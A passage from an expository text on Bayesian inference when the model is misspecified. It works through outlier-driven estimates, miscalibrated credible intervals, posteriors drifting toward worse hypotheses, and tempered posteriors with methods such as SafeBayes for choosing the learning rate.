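Even when the posterior concentrates on the best hypothesis, that hypothesis may be useless for the agent's purpose. Suppose a thermometer in a room at 20 degrees gives readings that vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 1, except that one reading in a hundred is the fault code 999. An analyst who doesn't know about the code assumes that all the readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around the room's temperature. The best hypothesis in this class is centred on the average reading, which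 is 29.8 degrees. With more readings, the analyst becomes more certain that the room is at about that temperature.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few strange readings can matter a great deal. On the hypothesis that the room is at 20 degrees, a single reading of 999 has a log loss of almost 480,000. Moving the estimate to 29.8 raises the loss on each ordinary reading by about 48 but lowers it by about 9,500 on each faulty one. Jewson warns that removing one outlier, or slightly changing how much probability the model gives to extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions. A common remedy is to use a distribution that makes extreme values less surprising, such as Student's *t*, but Jewson cites cases in which even this does not stop outliers from affecting a regression.

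The answer of 29.8 would be right for predicting the average of future readings, fault codes included. Grünwald and van Ommen call tasks like this "associated" with KL divergence. In a linear regression model with a fixed noise level, the best hypothesis also has the smallest squared error in the class. If the analyst estimates the noise level too, the best hypothesis's noise variance equals its actual average squared error. For the thermometer, the best hypothesis would be a normal distribution with a mean of 29.8 and a standard deviation of about 97. It gives the squared error accurately but almost no information about the room's temperature.

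### Credible intervals with the wrong width

An agent also needs to know how far to trust its estimate. Bayesians usually report a *credible interval*, a range to which the posterior gives, say, 95 per cent probability. In a smooth, well-specified model with plenty of data, such an interval also has 95 per cent *coverage*, meaning that if many analysts each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that the posterior comes to resemble a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable.

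Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) extended the theorem to misspecified models in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, which approaches the best parameter value instead of a true one. But the width of the posterior no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proved versions that replace the usual smoothness conditions with conditions on the shape of the log likelihood and the prior.

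For a model with one parameter and n independent observations, the two variances are approximately:

- Variance of the posterior: 1 / (nV)
- Variance of the estimate across samples: J / (nV²)

V is the curvature of the expected log loss at the best parameter value. When V is large, the fit worsens quickly away from that value, so the posterior is narrow. J is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log likelihood at the same point. It measures how strongly individual observations pull the estimate up or down. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two formulas agree. The agent computes the first formula from its model, but J depends on how the data actually vary. With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the second formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, called the "sandwich" variance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

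In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1, while the data have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then V is 1 and J is σ². With 100 observations and a nearly flat prior, the agent's 95 per cent interval is the sample mean plus or minus 0.196, whatever σ is. If the data are normal, its coverage is as follows.

| Real σ | Standard deviation of the sample mean | Coverage of the 95% interval |
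|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 49% |

When σ is 3, an interval with the right coverage would be three times as wide. Coverage stays at 49 per cent even with a larger sample, because the interval and the real variation of the estimate shrink at the same rate. The sample mean is still a sound estimate, since it approaches the correct value of 0.

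On Vassend's verisimilitude reading, an agent with a 95 per cent credible interval believes that the interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the value closest to the truth. If the agent formed such beliefs in many studies of this kind, its intervals would contain that value only about half the time. This low coverage therefore matters even if, as a Bayesian could argue, a credible interval only expresses a degree of belief and is not meant to have a particular coverage.

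### A Bayesian is certain of being calibrated

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen with frequency p. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, explains a strong version of the result for a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will snow. Take any computable rule that picks out days using only the weather so far and that day's forecast, such as "all days on which the forecast is at least 1/2". The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule picks out infinitely many days, the average gap between forecast and outcome on those days tends to zero. This is because the forecaster expects each gap to be zero on average, given everything that came before, so it expects the gaps to cancel out over time.

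This certainty comes from the agent's own prior, so it guarantees nothing if the prior excludes the truth. When the coin agent watches a fair coin, its average forecast on the flips where it favours heads tends to 2/3, because it is undecided on an ever smaller share of flips. Yet only half of the flips where it favours heads land heads. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the agent is certain that the overall share of heads will tend to 1/3 or 2/3. It gives probability zero to the set of sequences in which the share tends to 1/2, and a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem, the standard result that Bayesians converge on the truth, has the same limitation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that it only covers a set of sequences to which the agent's prior gives probability 1.

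No choice of prior removes the problem entirely. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. For example, if it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2, then the frequency of snow is 100% on those days and zero on the rest, so the forecasts are miscalibrated. Mark Schervish added that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails are still negligible, because every computable Bayesian gives the set of them probability zero.

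Belot argues that the failures are typical by a different standard. In the proof, two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days. Whatever the first player does, the second can add enough days that contradict the forecasts to spoil the forecaster's calibration, and can do so infinitely often. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task where failure is typical among the possibilities they consider.

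A set of sequences can be typical in this topological sense and still have probability zero. A forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 1/2 probability of heads is calibrated with probability 1, although the sequences on which this forecaster fails are typical by Belot's standard. The result therefore doesn't show that real forecasters usually fail, but it weakens Dawid's reply, which treats sequences as negligible because Bayesian forecasters give them probability zero.

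Demski's more practical complaint is that updating by Bayes' rule doesn't help an agent become calibrated. A person who noticed that events they called 80 per cent likely happened 90 per cent of the time would start giving higher probabilities, even without a theory of why they had been wrong. Bayes' rule has no separate step for this. The coin agent could correct its forecasts within the rule only if one of its two hypotheses predicted equal numbers of heads and tails, and neither does.

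## When the posterior moves towards worse models

A worse hypothesis can fit the data better than the best one for a while by chance. In a small class, the posterior eventually settles on the best hypothesis, as Berk's theorem describes. In an infinite class, there may always be another bad hypothesis that has fit the data well so far by chance. The posterior can then favour bad hypotheses forever, even if the agent was almost certain of the best one at the start.

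### A proof for classifiers

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that the posterior can move towards worse models. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that chooses the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data.) Their agent predicts a label from an infinite list of features, where the label and each feature are either 0 or 1. It considers infinitely many classifiers, each of which predicts that the label will equal one particular feature. Bayes' rule requires probabilities, so each hypothesis pairs a classifier with an error rate that is the same for every example. If the error rate is 0.2, the hypothesis assigns 80 per cent probability to the label its classifier predicts.

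In one version of the construction, 60 per cent of the examples are hard and the rest are easy, but the agent isn't told which are hard. One good classifier errs on 20 per cent of the easy examples and 20 per cent of the hard ones. All the others are right on every easy example but have only a 50 per cent chance of being right on each hard one, so each errs 30 per cent of the time overall.

Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 examples, 600 of them hard. A particular bad classifier has a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of getting all 600 right, but among the first 2⁶⁰⁵ bad classifiers at least one almost certainly did. The proof needs a prior that falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier. One such prior gives the lucky classifier a probability of about 2⁻⁶²⁴. The good classifier has made 200 mistakes. If all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, its likelihood is lower than the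 lucky classifier's by a factor of about 2⁷¹⁷. The posterior odds therefore favour the lucky classifier by more than 2⁹⁰ to 1, whatever the prior probability of the good one. The lucky classifier will still err on 30 per cent of new examples.

More data makes this worse. With each further example, the agent must go through about 1.5 times as many classifiers to find a lucky one, but the good classifier's relative likelihood falls by a factor of about 1.65. The classifier with the highest posterior probability keeps changing, and it is always a bad one.

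Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, the classifier with the highest posterior probability can err almost 36 per cent of the time, however large the sample. Using a slightly different construction, they prove that an agent that averages over the whole posterior can err almost 26 per cent of the time, though they suspect that the real gap is as large as it is for the most probable classifier. If the best classifier errs 1 per cent of the time, the averaging agent's long-run error rate cannot exceed about 8 per cent. The failure can occur even when the best hypothesis is extremely close to the truth in KL divergence.

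The data and the prior contain enough information to find the good classifier. A rule based on a bound called Occam's razor bound does so by choosing the classifier with the smallest value of

error rate on the sample + √[(ln(1/prior) + ln m) / 2m]

where m is the number of examples. In the example above, the lucky classifier scores 0.47, while the good one scores 0.26 if its prior was 1/2. The rule's error rate approaches the best in the class on every problem of this kind.

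The construction is artificial, and Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice. It needs infinitely many features that all become useless on the same examples. With only a million classifiers, by their analysis, trouble arises only for samples of fewer than about 20. If the prior fell as 1/k², the argument would no longer work when the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, although it would still work at 5 per cent. The way of turning classifiers into probabilities is less contrived. When Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians how they would do it, all three chose the same method.

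### Regression with points that are too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most widely used models in statistics. In their experiments, each hypothesis describes a number Y as a weighted sum of explanatory variables (covariates) plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. The agent does not know how many covariates it needs, so it averages over models with 0 to 50 of them.

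In the simplest version, the covariates are polynomials in a number X between −1 and 1. Half of the points have a random X and a Y that is pure noise around zero, and the other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The noise isn't constant, so the class is misspecified. Its best hypothesis belongs to the simplest model, in which Y is zero plus noise. After 100 points, the posterior's estimate is a curve that follows the noise, when it should be close to a flat line. The agent does very well when it sees only the noisy points, so its estimate gets worse when it also sees points that lie exactly on the correct line.

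The main experiment uses independent, normally distributed covariates, of which only the first four matter.

| | Wrong model | Control with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the points | All covariates and Y are zero | Same as the other half |
| Other points | Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise | Same formula |
| Noise variance | 1/20 at the noisy points | 1/40 everywhere |
| Covariates in the best model | 4 | 4 |
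| Lowest possible squared error | 1/40 | 1/40 |

The prior probability of the model with p covariates is proportional to 1 / [(p + 2)(ln(p + 2))²]. With 50 covariates available, this prior gives about 56 per cent to the model with none and 3 per cent to the model with four. Giving every model the same prior made no visible difference. The coefficients have normal priors centred on zero, and the noise variance has a standard prior scaled to 1/40.

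In Grünwald and van Ommen's runs with the wrong model, the posterior moved towards models with far more than four covariates as data accumulated. Until it had about 100 observations, the agent's squared error was about three times the lowest possible value. The agent also expected smaller errors than it made. It recovered eventually, but it needed many more observations with 100 covariates available than with 50. In the control, the agent predicted well and identified the right model, and having 100 covariates instead of 50 hardly mattered. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many covariates the agent using the wrong model would never recover, though an experiment with finite samples can't prove this.

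The failure can also occur without choosing among models. In a second experiment, the agent used Bayesian ridge regression, which always includes all 50 covariates and shrinks their coefficients towards zero only through a normal prior. The agent again predicted badly at first and then recovered very slowly, needing far more data than it did with a correct model. The usual Bayesian remedy, letting the data determine how strongly the prior shrinks the coefficients, did best of all in the control but failed with the wrong model.

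Grünwald and van Ommen tried many variations. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were near (0, 0) rather than exactly there. Most other priors didn't help, and one that initially helped no longer did when they increased the share of easy points. Three common non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of covariates, including cross-validation, also had serious problems. Lowering the learning rate, the exponent on the likelihood in Bayes' rule, largely repaired the agent's predictions.

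### How bad hypotheses combine into a good forecast

These results are consistent with the bound on total log loss, which holds for any class. The bound applies to the agent's predictions, which come from a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can have lower log loss than the best hypothesis even if every hypothesis in it is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a forecaster with low log loss can also encode the data in few bits. The agent can therefore predict almost as well as the best hypothesis while its posterior favours worse ones.

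An example from Grünwald and Langford uses three classifiers to show how this works. On each example, one of them, chosen at random, gives the right label. The other two give whichever label a single coin flip picks. Half the time all three are right, and the other half two are wrong. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time.

| | One classifier, with error rate 1/3 | Equal mixture of all three, each treated as certain |
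|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label when all agree | 2/3 | 1 |
| Probability of the right label when they disagree | 2/3 or 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected log loss | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| Share of wrong labels | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The mixture has lower log loss because it is less confident when the classifiers disagree. But whenever they disagree, the majority is wrong, so choosing the mixture's more probable label leads to more mistakes than following any one classifier.

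The same thing happens with the infinite list of classifiers. The lucky ones agree on new easy examples and split about evenly on hard ones. Their average forecast is therefore confident on easy examples and close to 50 per cent on hard ones, while the good classifier's hypothesis has the same confidence on every example. If 60 per cent of examples are hard, the mixture's log loss is about 0.42 per example, compared with 0.50 for the good hypothesis.

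In the regression experiment, the complex hypotheses that fit the sample nearly all pass close to (0, 0) but spread out elsewhere. Their mixture therefore has a much lower predictive variance at the easy points than at the others, even though each hypothesis assumes constant noise. This can give the mixture a lower log loss than the best hypothesis, as in the following invented example. The best hypothesis uses a variance of 0.025 everywhere. Suppose the mixture uses 0.005 at the easy points and 0.025 elsewhere, but its poor estimates raise the squared error at the noisy points from 0.05 to 0.07. Its log loss is then 0.80 lower at each easy point and 0.40 higher at each noisy one. On average, its log loss is 0.20 lower per observation, although its squared error is 40 per cent higher.

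For single hypotheses in this class, a log loss close to the minimum guarantees a squared error close to the minimum. The guarantee doesn't extend to mixtures, because a mixture of normal distributions with different means is usually not normal and so lies outside the class. One can picture the class as a crescent with the truth between its two tips. The point halfway between the tips may be closer to the truth than any point on the crescent, even though the tips are far from it. This can't happen if the class is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

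In one run of the regression experiment, the agent's total log loss after about 90 observations was more than 30 below that of the best hypothesis. Under the agent's own beliefs, such a lead was almost impossible. The agent gave the data x a probability M(x) in advance. If a hypothesis h generated the data, the expected value of M(x) / P(x | h) would be 1, so the chance of this ratio reaching e³⁰ would be at most e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. The lead is therefore strong evidence of misspecification, but the agent can't respond to it by updating within the class.

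### The conditions that fail

The theorems that guarantee convergence on the best hypothesis need stronger assumptions when the class is misspecified. According to Grünwald and Langford, they typically assume that the class is either simple or convex. Their infinite list of classifiers is neither simple nor convex. It has infinite *VC dimension*, which means that for every number n, its classifiers can label some set of n examples in every possible way.

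For regression, Grünwald and van Ommen examine a theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker whose conditions are among the weakest known. It requires that, for any chosen precision, finitely many hypotheses be enough to approximate every hypothesis in the class. The theorem applies with 50 or 100 covariates, which explains why the agent eventually recovers, but the condition fails with infinitely many. Even with infinitely many covariates available, the agent converges on the truth if one of the finite models is correct.

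### Whether a better model would avoid the problem

An analyst who plotted the regression data would see half of the points at (0, 0) and could choose a model with varying noise. Grünwald and van Ommen concede this, but argue that milder versions of the same problem may be harder to spot. Learning a model that lets the noise depend on the covariates in any way may take much more data. Making the class convex isn't a general solution either. In regression, it would mean allowing any mixture of normal distributions, which is impractical. In the example with three classifiers, the agent would probably converge on the mixture that gets half the labels wrong.

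Bayes' rule ranks hypotheses by log loss, and the agent's log loss is excellent, so one could also argue that nothing has gone wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that ordinary updating is the right choice for someone who only wants low log loss, for example to compress data. But many people use regression to predict averages or to find out which covariates matter. Ordinary updating would give them poor predictions and many irrelevant covariates, even though the class contains a hypothesis that serves both purposes well.

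A prior that favours simpler explanations more strongly does not reliably prevent this failure. The lasso prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero, prevented it in the original regression problem. But when De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) replaced the covariates with sine and cosine waves in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, ordinary Bayes failed with the lasso prior too, and its squared error at first rose as the sample grew.

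How often this happens with real data is much less clear. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", and they leave the question open in their original report. De Heide and colleagues compared methods on daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London. The horseshoe prior in the table also favours small coefficients but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

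| Method | Seattle, mean squared error | London, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, horseshoe prior | 6.53 | 1,169 |
| Ordinary Bayes, lasso prior | 6.16 | 1,201 |
| Lasso prior with a lower learning rate | 6.04 | 1,142 |

With the lasso prior, the lower learning rate reduced the error by 2 per cent in Seattle and 5 per cent in London, far less than the threefold difference in the simulations. These reductions could have occurred without hypercompression. A lower learning rate also strengthens the prior relative to the data, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that this can improve predictions even when the model is correct, if the prior allows for much larger coefficients than the real ones.

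## Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior gives the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does. Before multiplying by the prior, the agent raises the likelihood of each hypothesis to a power η, the learning rate:

P_η(h | E) = P(h) × P(E | h)^η / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all the hypotheses, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent keeps its prior whatever it sees. As η grows, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that fits the data best. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have proposed the idea independently several times since 1990. The tempered posterior is also called the power posterior or fractional posterior.

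If the coin agent uses η = 0.5, each head multiplies the odds for the 2/3 hypothesis by √2 instead of 2. Seeing 20 more heads than tails then gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 rather than a million to 1.

### A normal mean with 100 observations

Suppose an agent wants to learn a mean. It models each observation as normal with that mean and a variance of 1, and its prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations with average x̄, the tempered posterior is normal with

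variance = 1 / (1 + ηn)  and  mean = ηn x̄ / (1 + ηn)

The learning rate η and the sample size n affect the posterior only through their product ηn. With η = 0.5, 100 observations give the same posterior as Bayes' rule gives for 50 observations with the same average. The table shows the results for n = 100 and x̄ = 2.

| η | ηn | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation of the forecast for the next observation |
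|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.980 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.961 | 0.140 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.818 | 0.302 | 1.044 |

x̄ still comes from all 100 observations, so the agent doesn't throw away half of its data. It only becomes less confident, which helps if the model understates the noise. Le (2026) notes in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that with a flat prior, the posterior variance is σ²/(ηn), where σ² is the variance the model assumes. If the real standard deviation is 2 and the model assumes 1, then with η = 1/4 a 95 per cent interval contains the true mean 95 per cent of the time.

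### Updating as a trade-off

Weakening the likelihood looks arbitrary if a posterior is the probability that a hypothesis is true. It looks less so if the agent is choosing how to spread its belief. Let q(h) be the weight it decides to put on h, π(h) the prior, and L(h) the total log loss of h on the data. The ordinary posterior is the choice of q that minimises

Σ q(h) L(h) + Σ q(h) ln[q(h) / π(h)]

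The first sum is the expected loss, which is low if the weight is on hypotheses that fit. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior, which penalises the agent for changing its mind. The proof combines the two sums into one:

Σ q(h) ln[q(h) / (π(h) e^(−L(h)))]

The product π(h) e^(−L(h)) is the prior times the likelihood, which equals Z times the posterior. The expression therefore equals the KL divergence of q from the posterior, minus ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the expression is smallest when that divergence is zero, which happens when q is the posterior.

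The table gives three of the coin agent's options after one head.

| Weight on the 2/3 hypothesis | Expected log loss | KL divergence from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no change) | 0.7520 | 0 | 0.7520 |
| 2/3 (Bayes' rule) | 0.6365 | 0.0566 | 0.6931 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.4055 | 0.6931 | 1.0986 |

The minimum, 0.6931, is the agent's own log loss on that flip. Putting all the probability on any one hypothesis h gives a sum of L(h) − ln π(h), which can't be below the minimum, so the table also illustrates the bound on total log loss.

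Arnold Zellner reached a similar formula in 1988 by treating updating as information processing. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derived it without assuming any distribution for the data. Their posterior minimizes the sum of a penalty for poor fit and a penalty for departing from the prior. They require that the agent reach the same posterior whether it processes two observations together or in sequence, and prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence can then serve as the second penalty. No hypothesis has to be true, because the agent's probabilities express beliefs about which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss. Under log loss, that is the best hypothesis.

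The tempered posterior minimises η times the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, where η is the learning rate. Any constant η gives the same posterior whether the data are processed in one batch or two, so the argument is compatible with tempering but gives no reason to prefer it. Bissiri and colleagues treat log loss as needing no extra weight, even when the model is false.

### Losses other than log loss

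The same derivation works if L(h) is some other loss. The result, proportional to π(h) e^(−ηL(h)), is a *Gibbs posterior*. Suppose the thermometer in a 20-degree room shows 999 once in a hundred readings. The analyst can replace log loss with the absolute difference between the reading and the estimate, which doesn't require a distribution for the readings. The best estimate is then the median reading, about 20.01 degrees, instead of 29.8.

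An analyst can also choose the loss to match the task. Jewson reports that Jiang and Tanner used the rate of wrong labels as the loss for a classifier, and proved that this improved its predictions when the model was wrong. Bissiri and colleagues also allow updating on information that has no likelihood. For example, if an expert says that a quantity θ is close to zero, the analyst can add a loss proportional to θ².

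The learning rate η is harder to avoid when the loss is not log loss. Log loss has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to 1, but absolute error depends on the units. Recording temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies every error by 1.8 and narrows the posterior as if η were 1.8 times larger. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) argues that the agent must choose a learning rate that gives a posterior it would be prepared to bet on.

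Another option is to keep the model's distributions but score them with a loss that, unlike log loss, has an upper limit. One example is the *β-divergence* loss. For a normal model with a fixed variance it is, up to a constant, −f(x)^β / β, where f(x) is the hypothesis's density at the observation x. With β = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a hypothesis's loss on the worst possible reading is only about 1.26 higher than its loss on a reading it predicted exactly. Under log loss, the reading of 999 added almost 480,000 to the loss of the 20-degree hypothesis. Jewson notes that if the model is right, updating with a bounded loss usually makes somewhat less efficient use of the same data. If the model is wrong, different losses may lead to different answers.

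### Data that are only close to the model's

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a separate reason for tempering. They suppose that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data from the model. The agent should then condition on the ideal data being close to the recorded data, rather than equal to them, which gives a *coarsened posterior*.

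In the main version, "close" means that the KL divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies is below a tolerance R. The agent doesn't know R, so it gives R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. In a large sample, the ideal frequencies nearly match the probabilities under h. If the divergence of h from the recorded data is D(h), the chance that R exceeds it is e^(−αD(h)), so the posterior weight of h is its prior times that factor. The likelihood of h is proportional to e^(−nD(h)), so the agent is in effect raising it to the power α/n. A correction for small samples changes the power to

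η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The effective sample size, ηn, therefore cannot exceed α. Miller and Dunson's example is a laboratory test of whether a success rate is exactly 1/2. The prior gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates. To tolerate errors that shift the observed rate by about 0.02, they set α to 1,250. The table applies their formulas to samples in which exactly 51 or 56 per cent of the trials succeed.

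| Trials | Effective sample size | Ordinary probability of 1/2, at 51% | Coarsened probability, at 51% | Coarsened probability, at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 556 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,235 | below 0.0001% | 96% | 0.4% |

The ordinary posterior eventually rejects the simple hypothesis because of a deviation that could be a recording error. The coarsened posterior does not reject it for such a deviation, but still does when the deviation is well beyond the tolerance.

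The drawback is that the agent stays uncertain forever, even if the data turn out to be clean. It also can't update step by step with a fixed rule, because each new observation lowers the power on all the earlier ones.

Miller and Dunson also applied the method to data from two groups whose distributions were not quite normal. The ordinary posterior kept adding normal groups as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. The result may not carry over to other data. *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components in a Finite Mixture* argues that tempering is not a dependable way to find the number of groups.

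Avella Medina and colleagues offer a more general argument for weakening the likelihood. They assume a small probability of misspecification that shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, and measure the expected KL divergence between the agent's posterior and the one it would have with the right model. In large samples, the learning rate that minimises this divergence is below 1.

### What a fixed learning rate leaves unchanged

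Multiplying every log loss by the same positive constant doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest loss, so with a fixed η the posterior generally settles on the same hypothesis as it would without tempering. Avella Medina and colleagues prove this for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, where tempering changes the posterior's width but not its limiting centre. The thermometer analyst who tempers a normal model still concludes that the room is at 29.8 degrees. With the fair coin, tempering only slows the swings in the agent's odds, which vary as much after 4,000 flips with η = 0.5 as they do after 1,000 flips without tempering.

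Large classes can be an exception, because the ordinary posterior may never reach the best hypothesis. In the classifier example, the lucky bad classifier had a prior of about 2⁻⁶²⁴ but a likelihood about 2⁷¹⁷ times that of the good one. With η = 0.5, this likelihood advantage shrinks to less than 2³⁶⁰, which is too small to make up for the tiny prior. If the good classifier had a prior of 1/2, it is ahead by more than 2²⁶⁰ to 1.

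One learning rate also can't correct the coverage of every parameter's interval. Suppose a model estimates two independent means and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of observation, but the true values are 2 and 0.5. The first mean's interval has the right coverage at η = 1/4, and the second's at η = 4. If the agent uses 1/4, the second interval is four times too wide. In general, the tempered variance V⁻¹/(ηn) matches the sandwich variance only if J is a multiple of V. Jewson describes methods that correct the whole matrix by changing the shape of the log likelihood instead of its weight.

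Forecasts may hardly change at all. In the normal example, halving η raised the posterior standard deviation by 41 per cent but that of the forecast by only 0.5 per cent, because most of the uncertainty about the next observation is noise. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that in large samples the choice of η makes almost no difference to forecasts, under these conditions:

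- The learning rate stays between two fixed positive limits as the sample grows.
- Near the best parameter value, a small change in the parameter makes at most a proportionally small change in the forecast.
- The tempered posterior concentrates on the best parameter value, and the maximum likelihood estimate approaches it too.

All the tempered forecasts then converge on the forecast from the maximum likelihood estimate, even if the model is wrong and has infinitely many parameters. McLatchie (2025) explains the result in an essay of the same name. A tempered forecast's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the maximum likelihood forecast plus the maximum likelihood forecast's distance from the truth. Only the first distance depends on η, and it shrinks to zero, leaving the second, which is the model's error.

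If the real standard deviation in the normal example is 2, the forecast should have a variance of 4, but the model assumes a noise variance of only 1. With a flat prior, the agent could get a forecast variance of 4 only by setting η to 1/300. It would then have about as much information about the mean as a third of one observation provides.

In small samples, η can affect forecasts. After three tails in a row, an agent with a uniform prior over coin biases forecasts heads with probability 0.20 at η = 1 and 0.29 at η = 0.5. The maximum likelihood forecast is zero, so its log loss would be infinite if the next flip were heads. McLatchie and colleagues found that η still mattered in some samples of 100 coin flips. The theorem is also consistent with the benefits of tempering in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where about 100 observations were too few for the posterior to concentrate among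 models with up to 50 covariates.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, show that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate even when η shrinks as data accumulate, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For the posterior mean to have the estimate's usual sampling behaviour, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. In the normal example, this is because the prior pulls the mean away from x̄ by about x̄/(ηn), which is negligible beside the sampling error of 1/√n only if η√n grows without limit. The coarsened posterior's η shrinks like 1/n, which is too fast for either result to apply.

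### Cold posteriors in neural networks

An experiment with neural networks seemed to support learning rates above 1. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, and averages the predictions from many settings of those weights. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that this average predicted worse than a single ordinarily trained network. On a standard set of small photographs, they improved the predictions considerably by "cooling" the posterior, that is, raising it to a power 1/T with a temperature T below 1. Cooling isn't quite the same as setting η = 1/T, because it also sharpens the prior.

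Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. One is that people select and clean the images in these data sets, so the usual likelihood is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect in their experiments to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. But Nabarro and colleagues still found the effect after building augmentation into the model properly. Other researchers blame priors that favour implausible networks.

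Another possibility is that the experiments didn't use the real posterior, which is too complex to compute exactly for a modern network. A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, treats the weights as independent. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, showed that this can make forecasts too uncertain, which cooling partly corrects.

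Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximations and four priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. Cooling helped a lot with mean-field methods and less with methods that train several networks and push them apart. Changing the prior made little difference. This suggests that cooling often compensates for errors in the approximation, although the study didn't test wrong likelihoods or more elaborate priors. McLatchie and colleagues' theorem can't settle the question, because its conditions never hold for Bayesian neural networks.

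## Safe Bayes and other ways to set the learning rate

The best learning rate η depends on how the data arise, which the analyst doesn't know, so the analyst has to choose η from the data. Treating η like any other unknown quantity, as a Bayesian normally would, fails in the cases where tempering matters most.

### Why Bayes' rule cannot choose η

Bayesians often set a quantity like η by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, which here means picking the value whose successive forecasts gave the data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log loss. But in the regression problem where half of the points lie at (0, 0), ordinary updating (η = 1) already has an excellent log loss, because a mixture of bad hypotheses can forecast better than the best single one. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this method tends to pick a value close to 1, which leaves the agent's squared error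 poor.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) point out in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that giving η a prior of its own doesn't work either. If the coin agent multiplies a prior for η by the tempered likelihood, it will come to favour values of η near zero whatever it sees, because every sequence of flips has a likelihood below 1 and a lower power always makes it larger. The agent could rescale each tempered likelihood back into a probability distribution, but this changes the hypotheses. A normal distribution with variance 1 becomes one with variance 1/η, so the agent would just be learning the noise level in a larger model.

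### The Safe Bayesian algorithm

Peter Grünwald's Safe Bayesian algorithm, or SafeBayes, changes one step in the marginal likelihood calculation:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Calculate the log loss one would expect on the new observation after drawing a single hypothesis at random from that posterior and forecasting with it.
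4. Add up these expected losses over all the observations.
5. Pick the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

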